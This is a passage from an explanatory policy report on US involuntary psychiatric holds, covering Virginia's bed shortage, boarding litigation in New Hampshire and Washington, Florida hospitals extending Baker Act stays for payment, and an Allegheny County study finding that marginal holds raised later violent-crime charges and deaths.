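|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1,359 | 3,959 | Not given |
| 2015 | 2,192 | 5,087 | Not given |
| 2019 | 6,649 | 8,089 | Not given |
| 2022 | 3,006 | 5,070 | 47.2 |
| 2025 | 2,688 | 4,981 | 27.5 |
| 2026 | 2,471 (projected) | 4,926 (projected) | 41.6 (part-year) |

Last-resort admissions rose by 389 percent in six years, and their share of all admissions grew from about a third to about four fifths. The law was probably not the only cause, since these admissions had already risen by 16 percent in the year before it took effect. But private hospitals can choose their patients, and once a state hospital had to take anyone they refused, they could turn away a difficult patient without risking that person's release.

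The state could not staff the beds it had, and at times more than 60 percent of direct-care jobs were vacant, so the fall after 2019 does not mean that fewer people needed a bed. In July 2021 the state temporarily stopped new admissions at five of its eight psychiatric hospitals for adults. People under detention orders then waited in emergency departments, often with an officer beside them. WYDaily (2023) traced many cases of people missing out on crisis care to the 2014 law.

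Staffing has since improved, but the hospitals still run at 95 to 100 percent of capacity, well above the 85 percent that the department considers safe. Criminal courts now send most of the patients. On June 4, 2026, 63.6 percent were there on forensic orders, such as orders for treatment to make them competent to stand trial. Patients sent to restore their competency stay an average of 127.5 days, while more than half of those admitted under civil detention orders leave within 30 days. One competency patient can therefore occupy a bed that four or more civil patients might have used in turn.

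Nearly 30 percent of competency admissions between 2022 and 2025 involved only misdemeanors, such as trespassing. The department suspects that officers sometimes arrest people in crisis because jail seems a quicker way into a hospital than the civil process. If so, the shortage of civil beds leads to arrests that make it worse, because each of those arrests can fill a bed for months.

Officers stay with a person until a facility accepts custody, which can keep a deputy from a small agency off patrol for a whole shift or longer. Some agencies have responded by leaving people at state hospitals that have not accepted them. This happened an average of 77 times a month in fiscal 2023, 51 in 2025 and 66 in 2026. The department calls the practice unsafe because the person may not have had medical checks and the hospital may not have a staffed bed. The practice also lets people from those agencies'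 areas go ahead of others who are waiting in emergency departments.

In its June 2026 report, DBHDS acknowledged that some people assessed as needing inpatient care "are being released without treatment." The 2014 law was meant to end such releases. It settled which hospital was responsible for the person but did not add beds or nurses.

### Attempts to relieve the pressure

Most of the state's recent measures are meant to keep people out of its hospitals or move them out sooner. In fiscal 2026, the state expected to spend about $9.7 million on short stays in private hospitals and $38 million on housing and other support for patients who were hard to discharge. It also funded 104 places in group homes, and 100 of them were open to patients by June. Community services staff can now refer people to many private and state hospitals through one online platform. They still contact an average of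 25 to 30 private hospitals before asking a state hospital to admit someone.

The number of patients who are well enough to leave but have nowhere to go fell from a peak of 251 in May 2019 to 81 in June 2025. Part of that drop may be due to a narrower definition the department adopted in January 2025.

Other changes aim to free up police and evaluators. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 878* (2026), approved in April, amended the rules on transport under both orders. Magistrates can now assign the drive to a relative, a friend or a trained contractor if that is safe. Departments can also use auxiliary and retired officers, although a retired officer cannot take someone into custody without an order. In Hampton, until July 2027, clinicians at a hospital with a psychiatric emergency department can do the evaluation instead of the community services board.

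### What a magistrate's approval adds

The case for early approval is that someone who works for neither the police nor a hospital makes the decision. The petitioner has to swear to specific facts, which discourages exaggeration and leaves a record that a lawyer can challenge at the hearing. These safeguards matter most when the petitioner is an estranged spouse or an angry neighbor and no official has yet met the person named in the petition.

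Magistrates can also approve petitions quickly. In the Deeds case, the magistrate took 20 minutes after receiving the petition, compared with the 74 minutes lost because nobody called the evaluator. When waiting for a magistrate would take too long, officers can act alone.

However, a magistrate who hears only one side has little way to tell if it is wrong. If a man's brother swears that he threatened to shoot himself, the magistrate will probably sign the order, and should. The man might have explained that he was quoting a film, or that he and his brother are fighting over their mother's house, but nobody has to ask him. A magistrate's approval adds even less protection when an officer has already taken the person into custody, because by then the person is in the hospital and about to be evaluated anyway.

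The second order is a more serious check because the magistrate has a clinician's evaluation to read, but few magistrates have the training to disagree with one. Under the version of section 37.2-809 that takes effect in July 2027, if the evaluator advises against detention, whoever initiated the custody can ask to speak to the magistrate, and the person being held stays in custody until the magistrate decides. The section gives that person no equivalent right to argue against an evaluator who recommends detention.

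The share of petitions that magistrates approve would help show how much scrutiny they apply, although a high share could also mean that evaluators bring them only strong cases. The state's annual report does not include this figure. The 2014 law requires figures on notifications, facilities contacted, detentions, lengths of stay and costs, but not on refused petitions. In the first years after the law took effect, clinicians completed about 200 evaluations for involuntary hospitalization each day, and magistrates issued about 70 temporary detention orders. Most people evaluated were therefore not detained under an order, but evaluators may have screened out nearly all of them before a magistrate saw their cases.

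On this evidence, a magistrate's approval is worth having because it adds little burden, but it is a weak protection by itself. The commitment hearing within about three days protects the person more because they can answer the evidence. Virginia could strengthen the magistrate's review without much added burden by letting the person, or a lawyer on call, speak to the magistrate before the second order. Magistrates already have to be available around the clock, and the one in the Deeds case heard the petitioner from another county.

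## When holds outlast their limits: New Hampshire, Washington and Florida

When nobody can find a psychiatric bed before emergency custody ends, Virginia law requires a state hospital to take the person. Elsewhere, the person may stay in the emergency department for days or weeks until a bed is free. This practice, called boarding, can keep people detained long after the law entitles them to a hearing or to treatment. Officials in New Hampshire and Washington argued that their laws allowed it. In Florida, by contrast, newspapers reported that a private hospital with beds to fill was holding patients longer than necessary because insurers paid for each extra day.

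### New Hampshire's three-day rule

Boarding first appeared in New Hampshire in 2012, when demand for mental health services began to outpace the supply of inpatient beds, according to New Hampshire Public Radio. Yet state law requires that once an approved clinician certifies someone for involuntary emergency admission, an officer or ambulance take them "immediately" to a designated receiving facility, a hospital the state has approved for involuntary patients. A court must hold a probable cause hearing within three days, not counting Sundays and holidays. The admission can last ten days, not counting weekends, unless someone files a new petition or asks a court for a longer commitment.

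On August 25, 2020, a psychiatric resident reported that a woman identified in court papers as Jane Doe was so unable to care for herself that she risked death or serious injury. Police took her to the emergency department at Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center in Lebanon, and a psychiatrist certified her the same day. Dartmouth-Hitchcock was not a receiving facility, and no receiving facility had a bed for her. On September 2, her lawyer learned that 60 people were waiting for New Hampshire Hospital, the state psychiatric hospital, and that Doe was tenth in line. The lawyer said Doe was in a windowless room.

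She reached New Hampshire Hospital on September 11 and had her hearing on September 15, when the court found probable cause for her admission. By the statute's count, 17 days had passed since the psychiatrist certified her. If the three days ran from the certificate, her hearing should have been held by August 28. She filed a habeas corpus petition the day after the hearing, and a superior court judge ordered her release because the hearing had come too late.

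The state appealed, arguing that the hearing was on time. It said an "admission" happened only when a receiving facility physically accepted the patient, so the three days had started on September 11. The health department's rules had reflected this reading since at least 1981. Under this reading, time spent waiting for a bed did not count, so a worse shortage led to a later hearing. The health commissioner also argued that she could spend only what the legislature gave her, and that clinicians at private hospitals should not be able to commit the state to treating people it had no room for.

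In *Jane Doe v. Commissioner* (2021), the New Hampshire Supreme Court rejected both arguments. The statute provides for admission "to the state mental health services system," and the judges held that admission happens when the clinician completes the certificate. From then on the person is in the state's custody and cannot leave. Nobody has to examine them again at the receiving facility, which suggested to the judges that the admission had already happened. They also held that a lack of money does not excuse an agency from a duty the legislature has imposed, although the agency may set reasonable priorities among the people it must serve.

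California's legislature settled a similar question by starting its 72-hour period at the moment of detention. In a 2020 case on which New Hampshire's lawyers relied, Massachusetts's highest court held instead that the state's three-day hospitalization period did not begin when someone first restrained the patient, so time spent boarding in an emergency department did not count toward it. Massachusetts law requires a second examination at the psychiatric facility and sets no time limit on the preliminary evaluation in the emergency department. The judges saw "no realistic alternative" to boarding and declined to set a deadline themselves, but they urged the legislature to do so.

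The New Hampshire judges did not say how Jane Doe's ten-day limit should have applied. If it also ran from the date of the certificate, it would have expired on September 8, three days before she reached the hospital that was supposed to treat her.

### Hearings for people still waiting

The governor issued an executive order after the ruling, but the health department did not adopt emergency rules until March 2022, ten months after the ruling. From that month, hospitals arranged telephone hearings for emergency department patients who had waited three days or longer. Courts held 1,773 hearings for certified patients between March and September 2022, according to *John Doe, et al. v. Commissioner* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, 2023). A single court then took over all the hearings and gave hospitals its schedule.

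A judge on the telephone cannot see the patient, and a patient in a crowded emergency department may have nowhere private to talk to a lawyer. But New Hampshire generally bars staff, for 48 hours before the hearing, from giving the patient medication that would impair their judgment or their ability to prepare. California lacks this safeguard and only requires that the hearing officer be told about recent medication.

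In November 2018, the ACLU of New Hampshire had filed a federal class action over the missing hearings. Once hearings were taking place, it amended the complaint to argue that their procedures were inadequate. The federal court dismissed the amended complaint in March 2024, so the patients kept their right to a hearing but did not win better procedures.

The state's hospitals had joined the same lawsuit with their own claim. New Hampshire law requires them to run emergency departments around the clock, and the state did not pay them for boarding uninsured patients. A staff shortage limited New Hampshire Hospital to using about 145 of its 187 beds. In February 2023, Judge Landya McCafferty ruled that the state was violating the Fourth Amendment by filling the hospitals' emergency departments with its patients. The amendment bars unreasonable seizures of property as well as of people.

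In May 2023, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire gave the health commissioner 12 months to begin moving each certified patient to a receiving facility as soon as practicable, and within six hours of receiving the certificate from the hospital. Connecticut Public's *Judge gives NH more time to end ER boarding of psychiatric patients* (2024) reported that Judge McCafferty later extended the deadline to December 2024 and then to the end of March 2025. The hospital association agreed to the second extension because it thought the state was making progress.

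The six-hour limit is much stricter than the three-day rule, but it protects the hospitals' property. Patients in those emergency departments benefit only indirectly, and the hospitals could agree to give the state more time without asking the patients.

The number of people waiting has fallen since the injunction:

| Date | People waiting |
|---|---|
| October 31, 2018 | About 46 adults and 4 children |
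| September 2, 2020 | 60 people, for New Hampshire Hospital alone |
| May 19, 2023 | 32 adults and 17 children |
| Early 2025 | In the teens or 20s on a typical day |

The 2018 figures come from the ACLU of New Hampshire, and those for 2023 and 2025 come from New Hampshire Public Radio (2023, 2025). Single-day counts can mislead because the list changes daily, so the average is better evidence. The average daily waitlist was 43 percent lower in 2024 than in 2023, according to a state announcement that the City of Rochester, New Hampshire, published. The average wait for involuntary patients fell from 4.8 days in January 2024 to 2.4 days in September. Late that year, no adults were waiting for the first time since the state began tracking the list.

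The state had reopened beds at New Hampshire Hospital, opened a walk-in crisis center and two small residential homes, and helped 19 patients move from the hospital into apartments by paying landlords. A planned private hospital with 144 beds would have added far more capacity, but the plan failed when the developer and the town could not agree on terms.

Even so, an average wait of 2.4 days is almost ten times the six-hour limit. In April 2025, state officials returned to court and had 90 days to propose an alternative to the limit. NAMI New Hampshire's *ED Boarding*, an advice page for patients and families updated in May 2026, still describes transfers as taking days more often than hours.

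### Washington's single-bed certifications

Washington tried to solve its shortage of psychiatric beds by certifying beds in ordinary hospitals. State law allowed detention only in certified evaluation and treatment facilities or state hospitals. Each single-bed certification made an exception that let a community hospital hold one patient. Schlicher, an emergency physician and lawyer, points out that this turned a medical bed into a psychiatric one on paper without adding any resources.

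In Pierce County, officials faxed a certification request to Western State Hospital whenever the certified facilities were full. Witnesses said the hospital never asked why and always approved. One testified that the use of these certifications had "pretty much exploded" within seven years. A court commissioner found that patients held this way received no psychiatric care, and ruled that the county could not use the certifications to relieve overcrowding. The county and the state's Department of Social and Health Services defended the practice, according to FindLaw's text of the opinion.

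In *In re the Detention of D.W., et al* (2014), the Washington Supreme Court unanimously upheld the commissioner's ruling. A certification needed a reason specific to the patient, which might be a need for dialysis that a psychiatric unit cannot provide. The state could not issue one "merely because there is a generalized lack of room at certified facilities," in the words quoted by the Washington State Hospital Association's *Supreme Court Decision*. The court based its decision on the state's commitment statute, not the constitution, according to Relias Media's *Washington State Supreme Court Bans Boarding of Psychiatric Patients in Hospital EDs*, so the legislature was free to change the rule.

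The Washington ruling, which Schlicher calls a "legal grenade," did not create any beds or require any hospital to accept patients. The law firm Ogden Murphy Wallace warned in *Washington Supreme Court Bans Psychiatric Boarding* that a hospital with no certified bed available might have to choose between letting a seriously ill patient leave and detaining them anyway. Virginia's bed-of-last-resort law, passed the same year, dealt with that choice.

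Briley and Whiteaker (2014) told the state's hospitals in *Single Bed Certification* that the court had delayed the effect of its decision until December 26, 2014. The department had already issued an emergency rule in September, *WSR 14-20-007* (2014), that let more types of places take patients under single-bed certifications, including hospitals without a psychiatric unit if they could provide psychiatric services. Another emergency rule took effect in December, and a third replaced it in April 2015, after negotiations with the Washington State Hospital Association.

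By October 2016, a facility had to attest that it was willing to provide or arrange an evaluation and individualized treatment before it could receive a patient under a single bed certification, according to the Washington Department of Social and Health Services' *Single Bed Certification* (2016). The department could again certify a bed on the grounds that the services a patient needed were unavailable elsewhere, but only if the patient would receive treatment at the certified facility. So the patient might still be in the wrong kind of hospital but receive some care, and how much depends on whether anyone checks that the facility has done what it attested to.

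*D.W.* concerned patients held without treatment, while the New Hampshire case concerned delayed hearings. A Washington patient could therefore have had a claim even if every hearing had been on time, and excellent treatment at Dartmouth-Hitchcock would not have weakened Jane Doe's claim.

### Florida's Baker Act and the petition

Florida's commitment law is commonly called the Baker Act, after Maxine Baker, the state representative who sponsored it. It allows a hospital to hold someone for an involuntary examination for up to 72 hours. To keep them longer without their consent, the hospital has to ask a court.

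Florida had the highest rate of emergency detention in both national surveys, and about 22% of its detentions were repeats. The Baker Act Reporting Center at the University of South Florida collects the forms that start examinations, as well as court petitions and orders, from across the state.

A hold can last longer than 72 hours because a hospital can meet the limit by filing a petition, after which the patient waits for a court date. Suppose police brought Marta, the invented patient, to a Florida hospital at 5 pm on a Monday. The hospital files a petition on Thursday afternoon, just before the limit, and the court schedules a hearing for the following Thursday. On Wednesday, the hospital withdraws the petition and discharges her. She has spent nine nights there, six of them after the original limit, and no judge has considered her case.

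There may be nothing wrong with that. Patients often improve during a week in the hospital, and a doctor who no longer thinks Marta is dangerous should let her go without waiting for a hearing. But the record would look the same if the hospital had never expected to win at the hearing. The hospital also earns money from each of the six extra nights if the bed would otherwise be empty.

### The investigations of North Tampa Behavioral Health

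In 2019, the Tampa Bay Times reported that North Tampa Behavioral Health, a for-profit psychiatric hospital, made large profits by exploiting patients held under the Baker Act. The newspaper analyzed thousands of admission records and found that the hospital cut patients off from their families and used loopholes in the law to hold them longer, charging up to $1,500 a night. Some patients said they got almost no psychiatric treatment.

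The paper describes patients who were held past the 72-hour limit. Michael Jenkins hired a lawyer but could not get out for a week because the hospital never sent his paperwork to a judge. Robert Allen, who is deaf and did not have his hearing aids, was held three extra days for not taking part in group therapy.

The hospital belongs to Acadia Healthcare, one of the largest psychiatric hospital chains in the United States. A New York Times investigation of the whole company, published in September 2024 and reprinted by The Salt Lake Tribune (2024), found that Acadia had held people against their will when it was not medically necessary, to collect more insurance money. The article, *How a Leading Chain of Psychiatric Hospitals Traps Patients*, reported that North Tampa filed more than 4,500 petitions to extend involuntary stays between 2019 and 2023, or more than two a day. Current and former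 employees said the hospital was exploiting the rule that let it hold patients, and bill their insurers, once it had filed a petition.

The hospital filed most of those petitions after the Tampa Bay Times exposed it, so publicity alone did not end its heavy use of them. The count does not show how many were unjustified, since a hospital that treats very sick people will need to file some. The employees' accounts are more direct evidence of motive, though they do not establish how many patients were affected.

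WFLA, a Tampa television station, reported on a patient named MacKenzie, whose insurer paid more than $13,000 for about a week at North Tampa. She lost her job four weeks before she would have qualified for a state pension. Her family hired a lawyer, and the judge who heard her case ordered the hospital to discharge her immediately. A patient whose family could not afford a lawyer, or did not know where she was, would have had less chance of leaving early.

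Acadia told the New York Times that the patients in its article were not representative. Later that month, the US Department of Justice announced that the company would pay $19.85 million to settle allegations that it had billed government health programs for inpatient care that patients did not need. The settlement included no finding of liability.

Similar complaints long predate Acadia's ownership of the hospital. *A Dangerous Age* (1996), an article on the website Facing South, describes a newspaper's investigation of more than 4,000 commitment files from 1993 and 1994. Pinellas County, next to Tampa, committed more people than Dade County, which had twice the population. About two thirds of those committed were 65 or older, and they came from all over the state. The reporters found a pattern of financial conflicts of interest, including mental hospitals that had locked up people who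 did not belong there. The incentive therefore seems to come from the way Florida combines detention with payment by the day, and replacing one hospital's management would not remove it.

### Which remedies would work

Automatic release puts the most pressure on whoever is causing a delay, but it puts the risk on the patient. Jane Doe won her release although a court had just found probable cause to believe she was dangerous, and Gus Deeds went home in Virginia because an evaluator ran out of time. Release is much less risky when a hospital is holding someone for the money, because that person may not need to be there. But a rule that frees patients after 72 hours would not help Marta if filing a petition is enough to satisfy it. The deadline has to apply to the hearing, as it does for habeas petitions in California.

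A hearing in the emergency department can free people who do not meet the criteria while keeping the rest in custody. This makes it the best response when a shortage of beds delays hearings, though it does not shorten the wait for patients who lose. A hearing would also help in Florida if it came within a day or two of the petition. At present, a hospital can collect most of the extra payments before the court date.

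Judges could go further and require hospitals to explain why they withdraw petitions. A short answer, such as "the patient improved," would have to be enough, because doctors might otherwise keep people until the hearing to avoid the paperwork.

**Fines** make sense for a hospital that profits from delay, but they have to be large. Marta's six extra nights would bring in up to $9,000 at the rate the Tampa Bay Times reported. If a third of that were profit and regulators caught one case in 20, the fine would have to exceed $60,000 per case caught to make delay unprofitable. Fining a state for a shortage of beds makes less sense if the money comes from the budget that pays for beds. If the fine went to the hospitals boarding the state's patients, though, it would cover some of their costs.

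**Damages** are the only one of these remedies that can compensate a patient for a lost job. They arrive years later, if at all, and the *Rodriguez* case in New York showed how much a patient has to prove. A missed deadline may be easier to prove, because a court can read the dates from the file without hearing experts argue over a diagnosis. The New Hampshire hospitals also had an advantage over individual patients because they could pool their resources and describe a continuing loss of beds and staff time. They won the only order that set a deadline in hours.

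Public reporting costs little and makes the other remedies easier to use. In October 2024, the New Hampshire Department of Health and Human Services (2024) launched an online dashboard that covers boarding and its causes. Florida's reporting center already receives petitions and court orders, so it could report how many of each hospital's petitions judges grant and how many end without a ruling. If a hospital withdrew an unusually high share of its petitions, regulators would have a reason to read its files.

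New Hampshire admits the most severely ill people first, so someone who has waited for days can lose their place to a person who arrived that morning. The average wait can fall even while a few patients wait much longer than everyone else. A state that publishes the average wait should also publish the longest one.

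## Pennsylvania: what happened to people whom doctors disagreed about

In New Hampshire, Washington and Florida, the problem was holds that lasted too long or brought no treatment. A hold may also do harm even when everyone follows the rules. Three researchers tested this in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, by tracing what happened to 16,630 people after their first examination for an emergency hold.

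### The 302 process

Pennsylvanians call an emergency hold a "302," after the section of the state's Mental Health Procedures Act of 1976 that authorizes it. In Allegheny County, a relative or neighbor worried about someone calls a 24-hour phone line run by the county's Department of Human Services, according to the department's *Involuntary Commitment Petitions in Allegheny County* (2015). An official called a delegate decides whether the caller's account justifies an examination. The delegate may refuse if, for example, the caller did not witness the behavior. Police officers and physicians do not need a delegate's approval.

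*A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) reports that delegates approve 84 percent of calls. Family and friends made almost half of the referrals in its sample, police officers 22.5 percent and medical professionals 17.5 percent.

Police take the person to an emergency department, where a physician must examine them within two hours of arrival. The hospital is supposed to release anyone not examined in time, but psychiatrists told the researchers that physicians very rarely miss the deadline. The physician talks to the person and to whoever made the referral, and decides whether the person is a danger to themselves or others because of mental illness. The physician does not have to be a psychiatrist. Psychiatrists do the examinations at the county's main psychiatric hospital, where about 42 percent took place, but elsewhere a person could be sent to a locked ward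 without a psychiatrist's opinion.

In Pennsylvania, one physician's decision allows the hospital to keep a person for up to five days. Unlike in New York or Virginia, nobody else has to agree. To keep the person longer, the hospital has to petition the Court of Common Pleas, which usually holds a hearing about three days after the physician's decision. Public Source, a Pittsburgh newsroom, notes that a public defender represents most people facing a 302 petition. The court can extend the hold to about 20 days, and later by another 90 or 180 days.

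Suppose an officer had brought Marta, the invented patient in the earlier sections, to a Pittsburgh emergency department at 5:30 pm on Monday. A physician would have to examine her by 7:30 pm and could hold her until Saturday evening. If the hospital wanted to keep her longer, her hearing would probably be on Thursday or Friday.

| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Examined for a hold | 16,630 | |
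| Held for up to five days | 12,909 | 78% |
| Hospital petitioned for an extension | 6,551 | 51% |
| Court granted the extension | 4,759 | 73% |

In 63.1 percent of the holds, the detention lasted no more than five days. For some of these patients, the hospital petitioned for an extension and the court did not grant it. But in 6,358 cases, almost half of all holds, the hospital never petitioned, so there was no extension hearing. Some of these patients may have stayed on voluntarily, but the records do not include release dates.

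### Why a simple comparison misleads

To find out whether holds work, Emanuel and colleagues first compared people whom physicians held with people whom they released. They found no significant difference in deaths by suicide or overdose, or in violent-crime charges. This could mean that holds do nothing, that they help very sick people enough to lower their risk to that of healthier people, or that they help some patients and harm others.

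The patients who were held already differed from those who were released. Among patients whose diagnoses the researchers could see, 45 percent of those held had a serious mental illness, compared with 29 percent of those released. Physicians also notice things that databases don't record, such as whether a person who talks about suicide seems to mean it.

A randomized trial would solve the problem, but no ethics board would let researchers decide at random whom to detain. *Taking an Evidence-Based Approach to Involuntary Psychiatric Hospitalization* discusses the ethical and practical limits on such trials. Emanuel and colleagues instead used the way emergency departments already assign doctors to patients, which is close to random.

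### How chance decided some cases

A physician who finishes with one patient takes the most urgent case on the department's list. If two cases are equally urgent, the person who has waited longer goes first. A hospital has only two hours to complete the examination, so it has little time to wait for a particular doctor. The choice of physician therefore depends largely on who is free.

Whether a person is held depends a great deal on which physician examines them. The sample included 424 physicians at 14 hospitals. One physician held 11 percent of patients, while 46 held everyone they examined. These extremes may be partly due to chance, since some physicians had examined as few as 15 people. But even without the highest and lowest 5 percent of physicians, the rates ranged from 64 to 93 percent.

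Suppose a man tells his sister on the phone that he would be better off dead. By the time a physician sees him, he is calm, says he had been drinking and wants to go home. A physician who holds 93 percent of patients will probably keep him, while one who holds 64 percent may send him home with a referral to an outpatient clinic. His illness is the same whichever physician he sees, so if many patients like him do worse after seeing the stricter one, the hold is the likely reason.

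Economists call the physician's tendency an "instrument," meaning something that changes whether a patient is held but has no other effect on what happens to them. The calculation has five steps:

1. For each patient, work out how often the physician held other patients, leaving out this patient's own case.
2. Compare only patients who came to the same hospital in the same month and at a similar time of day, because they could have seen the same doctors.
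3. Measure how much the physician's tendency changes the patient's chance of a hold. A tendency 10 percentage points higher raised it by 8.3 points.
4. Measure how much the tendency changes the rates of deaths and violent-crime charges.
5. Divide the result of step 4 by the result of step 3.

For example, take 1,000 patients whose physicians' tendency to hold is 10 points higher than that of their colleagues. About 83 more of these patients will be held. The study's figures imply that about 2.1 more will face a violent-crime charge within three months and 0.8 more will die by suicide or overdose. If the extra holds caused all of this extra harm, each hold raised the risk of a charge by about 2.5 percentage points (2.1 divided by 83) and the risk of death by about 1 point. Apart from rounding, these are the study's main results. (A passage in the paper attributes the whole effect to a 10-point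 difference in tendency, but its table of results supports the smaller numbers used here.)

The method measures the effect only on judgment-call cases, the people whom some physicians would hold and others would release. Emanuel and colleagues estimate that they made up 43 percent of everyone examined. Nobody can identify them individually, because each patient saw only one examining physician, but the researchers could describe them as a group. Compared with the whole sample, they were more likely to be men, to have faced a previous criminal charge (34 percent versus 22 percent) and to have been referred by a relative (63 percent versus 49 percent).

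### Results for 1,000 judgment-call patients

In the three months after the examination, holding a judgment-call patient raised the risk of a violent-crime charge by 2.6 percentage points, from 3.3 percent. It raised the risk of death by suicide or overdose by 1.0 point, from 1.1 percent. The table shows what these increases would mean for 1,000 such patients, with 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the study's standard errors.

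| Within three months | If all 1,000 go home | If all 1,000 are held | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charged with a violent crime | 33 | 59 | 26 more (4 to 48) |
| Died by suicide or overdose | 11 | 21 | 10 more (2 to 18) |

That is about one extra violent-crime charge for every 38 people held and one extra death for every 100. The intervals are wide, so the true effect on deaths might be slight or nearly twice the estimate. A year after the examination, the estimated increases were still 3.3 percentage points for charges and 2.4 for deaths.

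A charge does not prove that a violent act occurred, and the category includes threats. The researchers preferred charges to convictions because a court may find a mentally ill defendant unfit to stand trial. They found no significant effect on criminal charges overall or on deaths from natural causes.

Emanuel and colleagues repeated the analysis in 19 other ways, varying the follow-up period, the physicians included and how they built the instrument, among other things. The estimates for both outcomes were above zero in every version. The increase in violent-crime charges was statistically significant at the 5 percent level in 17 of the 19 versions, and the increase in deaths was significant in 13.

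The main estimate appears to leave out the deaths of people who had already been charged with a crime, because time in jail might have affected their risk. When the researchers counted all deaths by suicide or overdose, the increase fell to 0.7 points and was no longer statistically significant. The full count is the more natural one for judging whether holds lead to deaths.

Among people referred by police, holds had no detectable effect on violent-crime charges. If a hospital releases a man who threatened his neighbor, the officer who brought him in may arrest him instead, which would raise the number of charges among released patients. The estimated increase in charges from holds was larger, at 4.6 points, when police referrals were excluded.

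### Jobs, housing and later care

Many people on holds risk losing a job. In the year before their examination, 56 percent of those with employment records had worked. Employers often treat several days' unexplained absence as quitting, and patients rarely get the chance to call work before going into the hospital.

The researchers could match employment records for just under half of the sample. They estimate that a hold reduced judgment-call patients' earnings by $1,128 in the quarter after the examination. Judgment-call patients who went home earned an average of $1,253 that quarter, counting those without work, so the estimated loss is about 90 percent of that average. The researchers report a 19 percent drop because they compare the loss with the average earnings of people who had jobs.

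These figures are too imprecise to take literally. The estimated loss for the quarter in which the examination took place was $1,679, but similar patients who went home earned only $645, and nobody can lose more than they would have earned. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. People held for five days or less had no significant loss, which suggests that longer stays caused most of the overall loss.

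Holds may also have led some people to lose their homes. Among those who had not stayed in a homeless shelter in the previous year, a hold raised the share using one within a month by 1.5 percentage points, from 1.2 percent. The evidence for this is weaker, since the result is significant only at the 10 percent level and fades after the second month.

These losses count against the assumption that a mistaken hold harms someone for only a few days. Losing a job or an apartment because of a hold harms a person long after release, and a court that ends the detention on the fourth day cannot undo that harm.

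The researchers found no clear sign that holds connected people to treatment afterwards, a benefit that might have justified the disruption. Among judgment-call patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, about 47 percent of those released used outpatient care. The estimate for those held was 2.8 percentage points higher, but the margin of error was about 12 points either way, so the study could have missed a real improvement or decline. Filled prescriptions for antipsychotic drugs did not rise significantly either.

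Emanuel and colleagues found little evidence that the deaths came from lower drug tolerance after release, the danger that critics of forced addiction treatment raised in California. The rise in deaths was significant among people with no diagnosed substance use disorder, and it grew over several months instead of peaking just after release. Because the study counted suicides and overdoses together and included few patients with an addiction diagnosis, lower tolerance could still explain some of the deaths.

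They also asked whether the examination itself, often after a ride in a police car, might cause the harm. To test this, they used differences in delegates' approval rates, which ranged from 73 to 95 percent of calls. They found no significant effect, but the results were too imprecise to settle much.

### Published objections

The most detailed criticism is *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, by Freddie deBoer, a writer who has been hospitalized himself and supports making involuntary treatment easier. He called for the paper's retraction. Pim Welle, one of the researchers and the chief data scientist at the county's human services department, replied in an interview with the psychiatrist Awais Aftab, *Q&A with Pim Welle on the New York Fed Staff Report*.

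deBoer's central complaint is that the held patients were sicker, so they would have done worse anyway. This is a good objection to the simple comparison, but the researchers made the same point and designed the study to avoid the problem. Their main estimate compares patients of stricter physicians with patients of more lenient ones, and illness would distort it only if the stricter physicians got the sicker patients.

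deBoer thinks they might have. A triage nurse could steer difficult cases to certain doctors, or a doctor could time lunch breaks to avoid them. Welle answers that the researchers claim randomness only for first-time patients within a shift, and that they checked it. Patients' recorded characteristics, including the reason for the referral and past emergency visits, helped predict whether they would be held but did not predict how strict their physician was. This is reassuring as far as it goes. It cannot rule out differences that no one recorded, such as how agitated a patient was on arrival.

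Another objection is that physicians may be strict about different kinds of patients. The method works best if a strict physician would hold everyone a lenient one would hold, plus some others, but one doctor may worry most about suicide and another about aggression. Welle says that physicians' tendencies were consistent across different kinds of patients. The paper's correlations for 12 pairs of patient groups are positive but modest, between 0.19 and 0.40, though small numbers of cases per physician would lower them. Better evidence comes from two versions of the analysis that let each physician have separate tendencies for, say, suicidal patients and everyone else. These gave slightly larger effects than the main estimate.

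deBoer's best argument is that physicians affect patients in ways other than by holding them. A lenient physician might also give better advice or make a more careful referral. The researchers point out that other doctors take over once a patient reaches the ward, but this does not help with patients who go home, because the examining physician is the one who sends them. If lenient physicians did arrange better care, their released patients should have used more of it, and the outpatient figures show no sign of that. Those figures cover only Medicaid patients and are imprecise, so the objection is weakened but not answered. Welle did not address it in the interview.

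deBoer also argues that deaths and violent-crime charges were too rare to support such strong claims. Welle replies that a sample that was too small would not have produced significant results. That does not fully answer the point. The paper gives a death rate of about 0.4 percent in three months for its control population, which would be roughly 15 of the 3,721 people released. With so few deaths, a result that only just reaches significance may have the right direction but exaggerate the size of the effect.

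The paper had not been peer-reviewed when it came out. Welle explains that economists usually circulate drafts well before a journal accepts them. In June 2026, the index EconPapers still listed *A Danger to Self and Others* as a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report.

On these arguments, the study gives good reason to doubt that holding judgment-call patients in Allegheny County made them or others safer, and it shifts the burden of proof to those who believe it did. The claim that holding them nearly doubled their risk of death is less certain.

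### Patients the study leaves out

deBoer and the researchers agree that the results do not apply to every hold. In their *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) for "A Danger to Self and Others"*, Emanuel and colleagues write that it would be wrong to conclude that all involuntary hospitalizations do more harm than good. Welle told MindSite News that abolishing the 302 system would be "a tragic conclusion" to draw, although he does think the county should use it less.

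The study cannot measure the effect on people whom every physician would hold, because none of them were sent home for comparison. Marta, who walked onto a freeway ramp convinced that cars could not hurt her, is probably one of them. A hold may well save such a person's life.

The sample also excludes repeat patients, because hospitals sometimes give them a doctor who already knows them. Of the 45,100 examinations in the county's records, 17,411 were repeats. It leaves out anyone under 18 or over 64 as well, since parents and caregivers often influence decisions about them.

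Allegheny County's physicians hold an unusually large share of the people they examine. Emanuel and colleagues think a shooting at a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital in March 2012, which left two people dead and seven injured, affected decisions in doubtful cases. Hospital staff had been considering another evaluation of the gunman, who had been involuntarily hospitalized before. In a county that holds only half of the people examined, the people whom doctors disagree about would be a different and probably sicker group, and a hold might help them.

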